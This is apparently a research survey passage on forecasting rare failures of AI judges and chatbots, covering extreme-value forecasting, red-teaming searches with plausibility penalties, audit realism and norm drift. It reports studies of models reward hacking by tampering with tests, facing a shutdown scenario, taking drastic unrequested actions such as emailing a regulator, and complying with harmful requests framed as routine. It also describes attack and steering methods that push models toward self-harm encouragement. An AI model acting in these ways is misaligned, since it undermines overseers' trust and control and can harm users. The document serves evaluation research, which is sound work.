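Replaying a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures without searching for them. A query that gets a safe answer once may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer the next time. They used the highest of these chances in a small sample of queries to predict the highest chance in a large sample.

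Let p be a query's probability of producing the harmful output. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggest that −log p for the riskiest query in a sample should shrink by a constant factor each time the sample grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has p = 0.001, and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.01. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 3 to 2, so it is multiplied by two-thirds. It should then reach 1.33 in 10,000 queries, where p is about 0.05, and 0.89 in 100,000, where p is about 0.13. Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in each sample.

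They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. They also forecast a quantity closer to an error rate, the share of queries whose chance of producing a telltale word would exceed some threshold, such as 50%, when no more than a tiny fraction of the sampled queries exceeded it. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. A method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of only the riskiest, was off by a factor of thousands.

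A language model wrote the queries, so they weren't ordinary traffic. For each substance, the same instruction produced both the small sample and the large one, so the distribution of queries didn't change between test and use. Jones and colleagues contrast their approach with optimization, which can find cases "too rare to ever come up in practice" and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. Their forecasts will miss failures that look nothing like the riskiest queries in the sample.

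For the care-home judge, the developer would collect 1,000 real notices that people agree describe wrongdoing and record the probability the judge gives to "acceptable" for each. From the ten highest probabilities, the developer could estimate how high the probability might get in 100,000 such notices. Rossolini's results for image classifiers give some reason to check the least confident verdicts first.

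### Choosing which ordinary inputs to label

Searched failures could still help a developer estimate an error rate by guiding which ordinary inputs to label. Uesato and colleagues did something similar with their predictor, but this method needs only a log of real inputs and some rule for flagging suspicious ones.

Suppose a search on the care-home judge turned up many notices in calm, official language, and the developer builds a detector for such wording. The detector flags 20,000 inputs in a log of a million. People label 500 of these, chosen at random, and find 50 errors. Each labeled input represents 40 flagged inputs, so the flagged inputs should contain about 2,000 errors. A random sample of 500 from the whole log would include only about ten flagged inputs and probably one of these errors, so the search has made this part of the estimate far more precise.

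The developer also needs a labeled sample of the other 980,000 inputs. If people label 500 of them and find no errors, the true error rate there could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit of a 95% interval), or about 5,900 errors that the search missed. Each labeled input represents 1,960 inputs, so finding a single error would nearly double the estimated total number of errors. The developer would have to label about 1,500 unflagged inputs without finding an error to lower the upper limit to 2,000 errors.

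## Whether realistic search predicts better

Searched failures may predict ordinary ones badly because no user would type anything like the strings the search finds. If so, an obvious remedy is to limit the search to inputs that people might plausibly write. Rossolini's DN attack favored errors that survive small random changes to an image, but such errors may still never occur in use. In a realistic search, inputs must instead look as if they came from ordinary use. Researchers have tried to ensure this by penalizing improbable text, by building the search from real material, and by having a rater try to tell searched examples from real ones.

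### A penalty on improbable text

Let S(x) be the failure score, which measures how badly the judge fails on x, and let P₀(x) be the probability of x according to a language model trained on ordinary text. The search looks for the x that maximizes

S(x) + λ log P₀(x).

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the second term penalizes unusual text, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 0, the search optimizes only for failure and may well return the string. When λ is very large, the search returns the most probable text it can find, perhaps a routine greeting, which the judge almost certainly gets right.

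Suppose the search starts from the blunt sentence about the overdose, which the judge gives an approval score of 0.1. Adding the twenty random letters raises the score to 0.9 and lowers the natural log probability by 65, since the letters are one sequence out of about 2 × 10²⁸. Rewriting the sentence in official language raises the score to only 0.7 but lowers the log probability by just 10. With λ below about 0.004, the search prefers the letters. Between 0.004 and 0.06 it prefers the official wording, and above 0.06 it leaves the blunt sentence alone. (The search that Wu and Hilton used to estimate rare outputs makes the same trade-off at random, with their T in the role of λ.)

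*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used an objective of this kind to train one language model to attack another. The attacker continued harmless Reddit conversations, and its reward combined the safety judge Llama Guard's rating of the result with the log probability of the attacker's text, divided by its length. When the target was Llama-3.1 8B, 39% of its replies to the attacker were unsafe, compared with 2.6% of its replies to a model without this training. The attacker's tokens were on average about 1.8 times less probable than that model's. Reducing the weight on probability in the reward made the attacker's text even less probable.

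Hardy and colleagues also tried prompts that people had written to provoke chatbots, and these were less probable by the same measure than the attacker's text. Such a penalty favors what a language model would write, which isn't always what people write. It might steer a search away from the memo, because "dosage variance" is a rare phrase outside places like care homes. To avoid this, P₀ would have to come from a model trained on the judge's own inputs.

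A search can also exploit the penalty. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can score as highly probable even though nobody would write it. Hardy and colleagues divided by length, so hiding twenty random characters in a long, otherwise normal letter adds little to the penalty.

### How much plausibility success costs

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, measured the trade-off between plausibility and success more closely. They started from BLOOM, a tool in which one language model reads a description of some bad behavior, invents 100 scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user in a short conversation with the model under test. A language model then rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the behavior appears. Their extension, WILT, lets the simulated user revise its approach after seeing earlier ratings. It also steers the tested model's replies by choosing each token according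 to

log p(token | conversation) + β log p(token | conversation and an instruction to misbehave).

Both probabilities come from the tested model. This resembles the penalized objective, with β corresponding to 1/λ, because a larger β gives more weight to failure and less to what the model would normally write.

The table shows results for steering alone when the researchers tried to make Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, encourage self-harm. The behavior score is the average rating as a percentage of the maximum. Plausibility is the geometric mean of the probabilities the unsteered model gives to the reply's tokens. The floor bans any token with a probability below 1 in 10,000.

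| Steering | Behavior score | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 46.8% | 27.8% |
| Moderate (β = 1.5), with floor | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| Misbehaving distribution only (β → ∞), with floor | 100% | 24.2% |
| Misbehaving distribution only (β → ∞), no floor | 99.0% | 13.4% |

Moderate steering made the replies both worse and more plausible. Stronger steering reduced plausibility while making the replies hardly any worse. Plausibility rose partly because adding the two logarithms concentrates the choice on tokens that were already likely. When Skapars and Manino offset this by sampling more randomly, plausibility fell to 31.7%, still above the unsteered figure, and the behavior score was 97.6%. The trade-off was less favorable for Gemma-4-E4B, on which no method raised the self-harm score above 50%.

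These figures measure the plausibility of the model's replies, which the steering keeps close to what the model would normally write. A moral judge replies only with a verdict, so the text it receives needs to be plausible instead. Skapars and Manino also compared several ways of changing the user's messages, using about the same amount of computation for each. Repeating the conversation and keeping the worst result gave a behavior score of 51.0%, and letting the simulated user revise its approach gave 66.2%. Two methods that searched for extra tokens to add to the message, often producing repetitive and ungrammatical text, reached only 31.7% and 33.5%. The fluent searches were therefore more successful in this comparison, though the token searches might do better with more computation.

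### Real code and real instructions

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger built their searches from real material in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, a study Anthropic published in March 2026. They used Petri, the auditing tool whose scores Sheahan and Carroll compared with results on ordinary prompts. In a Petri audit, a language model plays the user and invents the tested model's surroundings, including its standing instructions, tools and the code it works on. Kissane and colleagues gave this auditor a library of real instructions, tool definitions and code to use instead.

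Realism was measured by asking a language model which of two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit, so it would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable. This is a fairer test than asking whether a single transcript looks real, because the model sometimes confidently labeled real sessions as tests.

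The audits looked for reward hacking. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug and told it to leave the tests alone, but the model could not pass one of them without tampering. Across 50 audits in five scenarios, the real material raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

The unrealistic audits may already have been informative. If a model tampers with tests about as often in an obviously artificial project as in a convincing one, the artificiality has little effect on this behavior. The close match that Sheahan and Carroll found also suggests this, though it may have other causes.

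Alternatively, the audits may still have been too unrealistic for the difference to show. At 32.8%, the rater identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behavior only when it is at least 99% sure whether it is in a test or in real use, and few of these audits may have been convincing enough for that. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model known for reward hacking, the more realistic audits produced slightly more reward hacking, but the uncertainty was large.

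The result is consistent with both readings, and 50 audits of each type may have been too few to distinguish them. With samples of that size, the study would miss a real increase from 40% to 60% about half the time. It also didn't measure how often the model tampers with tests in real projects, so both types of audit could be wrong about ordinary use even if they agree with each other.

### When the scenario gives the audit away

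Realistic details don't help much if the situation itself looks like a test. Kissane and colleagues tried another audit, in which the model learns that a newer version will replace it and has the chance to stop its own shutdown. Even with real instructions, tools and code, the realism win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and believable raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Giving the auditor real user messages to imitate when it tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also brought no substantial improvement.

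When Kissane and colleagues showed the rater pairs in which both transcripts were real, it tended to pick the conversations with harmful requests as the fake ones. A search that discarded everything such a rater rated as suspicious would lose many real cases of wrongdoing, which matter most for a moral judge. For example, if care-home staff seldom confess to hiding an overdose, the rater may mistake a real confession for a fake one. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias as a rater, so the bias isn't inevitable.

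Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, later tried to make every step of the audit more convincing. The auditor writes four drafts of each message. Each draft goes through two rounds of revision, in which a copy of the tested model points out anything that makes it look like a test and the auditor rewrites it. The copy then compares the drafts in pairs, and the auditor sends the winner. The realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In coding audits, running the tested model inside the software that real programmers use also helped, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

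Copies of the tested model both chose the messages and gave the final ratings, so some of the gain may come from fitting the audits to that model's preferences. But the models also made fewer unprompted remarks about seeming to be in a test, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. For GPT-5.5, such remarks were already rare.

In these experiments, making the audits more realistic raised an overall score for worrying behavior for three of the models and lowered it for GPT-5.5. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5's score came largely from drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The more realistic audits never combined all these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose. It refused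 when the harm was stated openly, but often went along when a believable person made the same harm part of routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning.

Sonnet's failure closely resembles the judge's failure on the memo, in which routine language hides the wrongdoing. A developer who had read only the standard audits would have expected Sonnet to refuse and GPT-5.5 to contact regulators, and might have been wrong about both in ordinary use. This is the best evidence in these studies that realistic search better predicts which kinds of errors occur. The evidence is still indirect, because Ahlqvist and colleagues compared audits with other audits and didn't check which failures occur in deployment.

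As the auditor made its messages more convincing, it also drifted away from the behavior it was supposed to test, as a search does when λ is too large. This happened most with GPT-5.5, which mentioned the purpose of the test in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried longer audits with many branches, using a similar amount of computation. The worst branches contained more worrying behavior than the refined audits did but were much less realistic. The choice of search therefore depends on whether a developer wants to find as many failures as possible or failures that users will meet.

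### Plausible failures can still be rare

Even a realistic failure may almost never happen. The penalized search looks for a single probable text, whereas the error rate depends on the total probability of all the texts the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge errs on one stock sentence that makes up one input in a billion. It also errs on official notices, which can take ten million different wordings, each making up one input in a trillion. The search favors the stock sentence because it is a thousand times more probable than any single notice. But the notices together make up one input in 100,000, so they cause 10,000 times as many errors as the stock sentence.

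Skapars and Manino's results show the same gap between how plausible a failure is and how often it occurs. They counted how many unsteered replies it took for the worst one to score as high as a single steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behavior, the number ranged from 11 to 898. For Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the scores for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching a steered reply took 63 unsteered replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

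The stronger search also changed how the models ranked. With plain BLOOM, Qwen3.5-4B scored more than 30 points better than Llama-3.2-3B on self-harm encouragement, but with WILT both scored almost 100%. Skapars and Manino reasonably assume that the stronger search comes closer to each model's worst behavior, but its nearly identical scores don't show a developer which model will encourage self-harm less often in use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn against ranking models by the failure rates in their Anthropic case studies, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They aimed the search at finding failures, so a low rate may mean only that they missed the setup that would make that model fail.

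Realistic search therefore helps mainly with identifying which kinds of failure could occur in ordinary use. It can rule out kinds that depend on inputs nobody would write, but estimating how often the remaining kinds occur requires other data, such as replayed traffic.

### What a test on moral judges would need

These studies measured the behavior of chatbots and agents, not moral judges. Much of the difficulty was in simulating a long conversation or a working computer, which a judge of single texts doesn't need. A judge's failures would be harder to identify, though, because people would have to label every text the search found, whereas an agent that tampers with a test has plainly misbehaved.

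For the care-home judge, a researcher would need a log of real notices, both as starting points for the search and as training data for P₀. The raters who try to spot the notices found by the search should handle such letters at work. They should compare each one with a real notice about an equally serious matter, so that they don't reject it merely for describing something bad.

The researcher could then run the search with λ at zero and at several higher values, and describe the kinds of failure found at each setting before looking at any ordinary errors. People would label a random sample from the log, and the researcher would count, for each setting, how many of the judge's errors in that sample are of a kind the search had found. If realistic search predicts better, the count should be higher at some moderate λ than at zero. The descriptions would have to be equally specific at every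 setting, because a vaguer description matches more ordinary errors.

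## Whether gradual drift leads to the failures search found

A log of real notices shows what a judge receives today. A year from now the care homes may write differently, or the public may expect more openness from them, and the judge will then make different errors even if nobody attacks it or selects texts by its score. Input drift is a gradual change in the texts a judge receives. Norm drift is a gradual change in what people judge right while the judge stays the same. (A model trained against the judge also changes what the judge receives, but the cause there is optimization pressure.)

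### An error set that moves

Let Pₜ be the deployment distribution at time t, and let Eₜ be the error set according to the verdicts people would give at time t. If the judge doesn't change, the rise in its divergence rate since time 0 has two parts:

Pₜ(Eₜ) − P₀(E₀) = [Pₜ(E₀) − P₀(E₀)] + [Pₜ(Eₜ) − Pₜ(E₀)].

In the first bracket, the inputs change while people's verdicts stay fixed, so it measures input drift. In the second, the verdicts change while the new inputs stay fixed, so it measures norm drift.

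Suppose the earlier judge, which screens letters for a chain of care homes, gets the official notices wrong and every other letter right, and that these notices are 1% of the letters. The homes then start drafting letters with a language model, and the share of such notices rises to 4%, which raises the error rate from 1% to 4%. Meanwhile, people come to expect a phone call on the day of any mistake, even a harmless one. Another 2% of the letters report a harmless mistake the next morning. The judge still accepts these letters although people no longer do, so the error rate reaches 6%.

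The developer could have used a search to anticipate the extra three points, because the notices were already in E₀, but not the last two. Suppose 90% of people accept the next-morning letter today and the judge gives it an approval score of 0.95. The difference is 0.05, so an optimizer looking for divergences with a tolerance of 0.5 will discard the letter. If only 20% of people accept it five years later, the difference is 0.75 and the letter is in the error set, although neither the letter nor the judge has changed. A longer search wouldn't help, since today's raters would confirm that the judge is right. Retraining on the failures a search finds today wouldn't help either, because it moves the judge closer to today's verdicts.

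Norm drift can also turn a failure that search found into a correct verdict. This happens if the judge condemns something that most people accept today but later come to condemn.

Search may still show where a small change of opinion would matter. In the earlier example of the manager who delays telling the family, people split evenly over a delay of two days, and the judge changes its verdict at three. If people become a little stricter and the even split moves to one day, the judge will also be wrong about delays between one and two days. A search that stopped just short of three days had already found the same kind of error, a delay that the judge accepts and most people don't. But it couldn't show whether people would become stricter or more lenient, and it would miss any reversal on a question that nearly everyone agrees about today.

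### Answers from newer models

Text from newer language models is probably the most predictable source of input drift. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured its effect on judges of mathematical answers. They trained three language models as judges, using three training methods for each. For each question, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model, one correct and one incorrect. The older models that wrote the answers solved between 17% and 26% of the problems, and the newer ones between 42% and 50%.

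The judges usually did best on the kind of text they had learned from. All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, and eight of the nine trained on the newer answers were less accurate on the older ones. Neither set of answers therefore seems to be harder for every judge, as the newer set would be if stronger models' mistakes were simply harder to spot. Retraining on newer answers always improved accuracy on them, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on the older ones only slightly.

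Nobody was trying to fool these judges, and correctness in mathematics doesn't change as norms do, so only the inputs drifted. Singh and colleagues didn't attack the older judges, so we can't tell whether a search would have found the errors that the newer answers later exposed. There is some reason to think it might, because many searches now use a language model to rewrite inputs. If language models also write more and more of a judge's ordinary inputs, those inputs will become more like the text that searches produce. A failure that looks artificial today might then predict the judge's later errors better than its current ones.

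Drift will be faster in some uses than in others. In OpenAI's replay study, changes in users' requests caused less forecast error than imperfect simulation of the setting did.

### Safety judges without an attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares attacks with more ordinary shifts, using four judges that decide whether a chatbot's output is harmful. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four chatbots, either directly or through one of four attacks, and people labeled 6,642 of the outputs. The researchers then compared the judges across attacks, chatbots and kinds of harm. The main comparison used 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

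The judges did little better than guessing, even when there was no attack. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs to direct requests, which were among the hardest outputs to judge, and on 58% of Gemma-27B's. Each combination of chatbot and attack had about 137 outputs on average, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly eight points.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of harm. It averaged 57% over all 100 requests (the paper also gives this figure as 53%), but 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. The paper also reports how well the JailJudge judge separated harmful from harmless outputs by Llama-3.1-8B under different attacks, measured as the probability that the judge scores a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probability was highest, at 0.64, for an attack that doesn't use a judge, and lowest, at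 0.48, for a version of the same attack that uses a judge's score to improve its prompts. We would expect this if optimization pressure makes a judge less reliable, but the result covers only one judge and one chatbot.

So judges that fail under attack also fail without one, at least on these outputs. This only weakly supports the claim that one failure predicts the other, because judges that are close to guessing everywhere can't differ much from each other. In addition, most of the attacks targeted the chatbot, so they tested the judge only indirectly, by producing outputs unlike those it had learned from.

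The low accuracies also don't estimate the judges' error rates in use. To save effort, the researchers ran another judge on all the outputs and had people judge only the ones it called harmful. People considered 1,437 of these 6,642 outputs harmful, so the sample consists largely of the first judge's false alarms. If 95% of a chatbot's replies to such requests were plain refusals, which any judge gets right, a judge that guessed on the other 5% would still be right 97.5% of the time. The sample also leaves out every harmful output that the first judge called safe, which is the kind of error the care-home judge makes on the memo.

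The researchers also tested each judge on outputs that most or all of the other three got wrong. When exactly one of the other three was right, the remaining judge was right only 34% to 45% of the time, and when all three were wrong, its accuracy fell to as little as 17%. The judges therefore shared many of their errors. By contrast, few of the failures that Bukharin and colleagues' trained attacker found in one reward model worked on another. The two studies used different systems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests an easy check, which is to try each failure found by search on several unrelated judges. A failure that works on several may be more like their ordinary errors than one that works only on its target.

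Shared errors also make drift harder to detect without human labels, because disagreement among judges won't reveal an error they all make. For some of the requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

### Gradual growth or a cliff

If new texts slowly replace old ones, errors will usually grow smoothly. When a share s of the inputs is new, the error rate is

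(1 − s) · e_old + s · e_new,

where e_old and e_new are the judge's error rates on old and new texts. This is a straight line in s, even if a single word can flip the judge's verdict on an individual text.

Errors can jump when many inputs change together. Suppose all the homes use the same template for notices, and each year head office replaces one more blunt phrase with an official one. For notices that hide an overdose, the judge's approval score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, then 0.35, then 0.6. If the judge approves anything above 0.5, it makes no errors on these notices until the third revision, then gets every one wrong. Monthly checks of its verdicts would have shown nothing unusual for two years.

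In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a cliff of this sort in chatbots' replies. They started from ethically sensitive prompts, such as a request for advice on settling a workplace dispute fairly. Another language model rewrote each prompt to add pressures such as a deadline, emotional distress or a conflict of interest, and later rounds of the conversation added more. They tested LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3.

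Jamshidi and colleagues gave each reply a robustness score and sorted the cases by their score before the added pressure. Cases that started at 0.4 or below fell close to the bottom of the scale, those above 0.7 stayed fairly stable, and those in between varied. They call this a "robustness cliff" and report that a line with bends fitted the scores better than a straight one.

This pattern compares cases with different starting points rather than following the same kind of case as it changes, so it doesn't show that a slowly changing input will suddenly cause failures. The two thresholds are also the boundaries the researchers used to group the cases. Moral deviation over repeated interactions is closer to drift, and the paper describes its growth as roughly linear.

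The scoring could itself produce a cliff. No person judged whether the replies had become worse. A program compared them with 24 templates for unsafe advice, a toxicity classifier scored the wording, and a list of phrases identified refusals. The paper defines the robustness of a reply y as

max(0, 1 − MDS(y) + RP(y)), with MDS(y) = 0.7 · SER(y) + 0.3 · LTS(y).

Here SER is the number of unsafe templates the reply matches, LTS is its toxicity and RP is the share of the listed refusal phrases it contains. A reply with no toxic wording and no refusal phrases therefore scores 1 if it matches no template, 0.3 if it matches one, and 0 if it matches more. Such a reply can't score between 0.3 and 1, where both thresholds lie. Elsewhere the paper says every component is rescaled to between 0 and 1, which would make the steps smaller, but doesn't explain how this fits the definition.

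Readers also can't check how large the cliff is, because the table has symbols such as μ₁ and σ₁ where the figures should be. Other tables have numbers, but they conflict. One gives LLaMA-3-8B the highest average robustness (0.62, against 0.46 for GPT-4o), while another, for robustness after stress, gives it the lowest (0.54, against 0.93). The study is a reason to look for thresholds in moral judges, but it is poor evidence that they exist.

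*A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked attacks from their early steps to their late ones and found no sudden drop in the judges' accuracy, which fluctuated or stayed flat. People didn't rate the later outputs as consistently more harmful. But accuracy was so low from the start that it could not have fallen much.

### What monitoring can miss

If thresholds do exist, search can find a failure before it appears in ordinary use, which counting errors can't do. In the template example, search could have found the failure two revisions early, but only if it had tried rewriting the first year's notices in more official language. The developer could also have recorded the judge's scores, not just its verdicts, and seen approval rise from 0.1 to 0.35. Search has a clearer advantage when a judge returns only a verdict, or when its score jumps as abruptly as its verdict does.

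Monitoring has practical limits even when a change is abrupt. The company behind a language-model judge may also update it without telling users, a problem that *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies. The paper proposes a monitor that keeps a set of human-labeled items, has the current judge score one of them at regular intervals, and raises an alarm when the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes.

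Li tested this by replacing one version of Gemini with another partway through a stream of 1,200 items. The two versions' average scores on each quality measure differed by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the monitor detected the change in 60 runs on each of two datasets.

| Labeled items kept | Judge scores one after every | Caught, chatbot answers | Caught, summaries |
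|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 5 items | 100% | 83% |

Even in the last row, the alarm typically came about 500 items after the change. A more common approach, which repeats a standard significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. These results are for quality scores, and moral verdicts might behave differently.

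In another of Li's experiments, quality dropped on a single topic and a single measure. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, but one that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of sampling. The kinds of failure a search has found, such as those on official notices, are a natural place to start when choosing what to track.

None of this detects norm drift, because the human labels are frozen. If neither the judge nor the labels change, the gap between them stays the same however much people change their minds. The monitor could even raise a false alarm if a new version of the judge reflected people's changed views, because that version would disagree more with the old labels. Li acknowledges that the method depends on the labels remaining valid and suggests refreshing them periodically.

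### Collecting the labels again

New labels can differ from old ones even when nobody's norms have changed. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection in readers' comments on German online newspapers, used GPT-4o to find 314 possibly wrong labels in a test set. Three annotators labeled those comments again without seeing the earlier answers. They changed about 64% of the labels, and the share of comments labeled as hate speech rose from 20.7% to 25.2%.

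That is a change to roughly one in eight labels across the whole test set of about 1,600 comments. Relabeling could have moved a hate-speech judge's measured error rate by several percentage points, even with the same judge and the same comments. The relabeling was meant to correct mistakes, so it doesn't measure norm drift. We also can't tell from it how many labels would have changed in a random sample, because GPT-4o chose which ones to check.

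To measure norm drift, a researcher could collect verdicts on a random sample of cases, then collect them again after a few weeks and after several years, using the same instructions and the same method of recruiting raters. If the majority verdict changed on 8% of cases within weeks and on 14% after several years, the 8% would mostly reflect chance differences between raters, and only the additional 6 percentage points would be evidence that norms had moved. Opinion surveys that have repeated the same moral questions for decades could supply some of the data, but their questions tend to be about general practices such as divorce, while a learned judge is given particular acts described in particular words.

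None of the studies above followed a moral judge while people's norms changed, so they give no estimate of how quickly its verdicts go out of date. Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, argues that a fixed representation of morality in an AI system could preserve its designers' early choices regardless of how human norms change, and that later systems might inherit it even after better versions exist. Waldner does not measure either effect. A developer who replaces the judge every year with a newer model trained on people's recent verdicts may avoid the problem.

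Repeated labels would also show how useful an early search had been. The researcher would save the failures and near-boundary cases that the search found in the first year, then take a random sample of the judge's ordinary errors several years later. Some of these errors would be on inputs that people would have judged the same way in the first year. Such errors come from input drift or were there from the start, and a good search could have found errors like them. Where people have changed their minds about an input, the error comes from norm drift. The researcher could check whether the norm-drift errors cluster around the saved near-boundary cases or lie where the judge and the first raters had firmly agreed.
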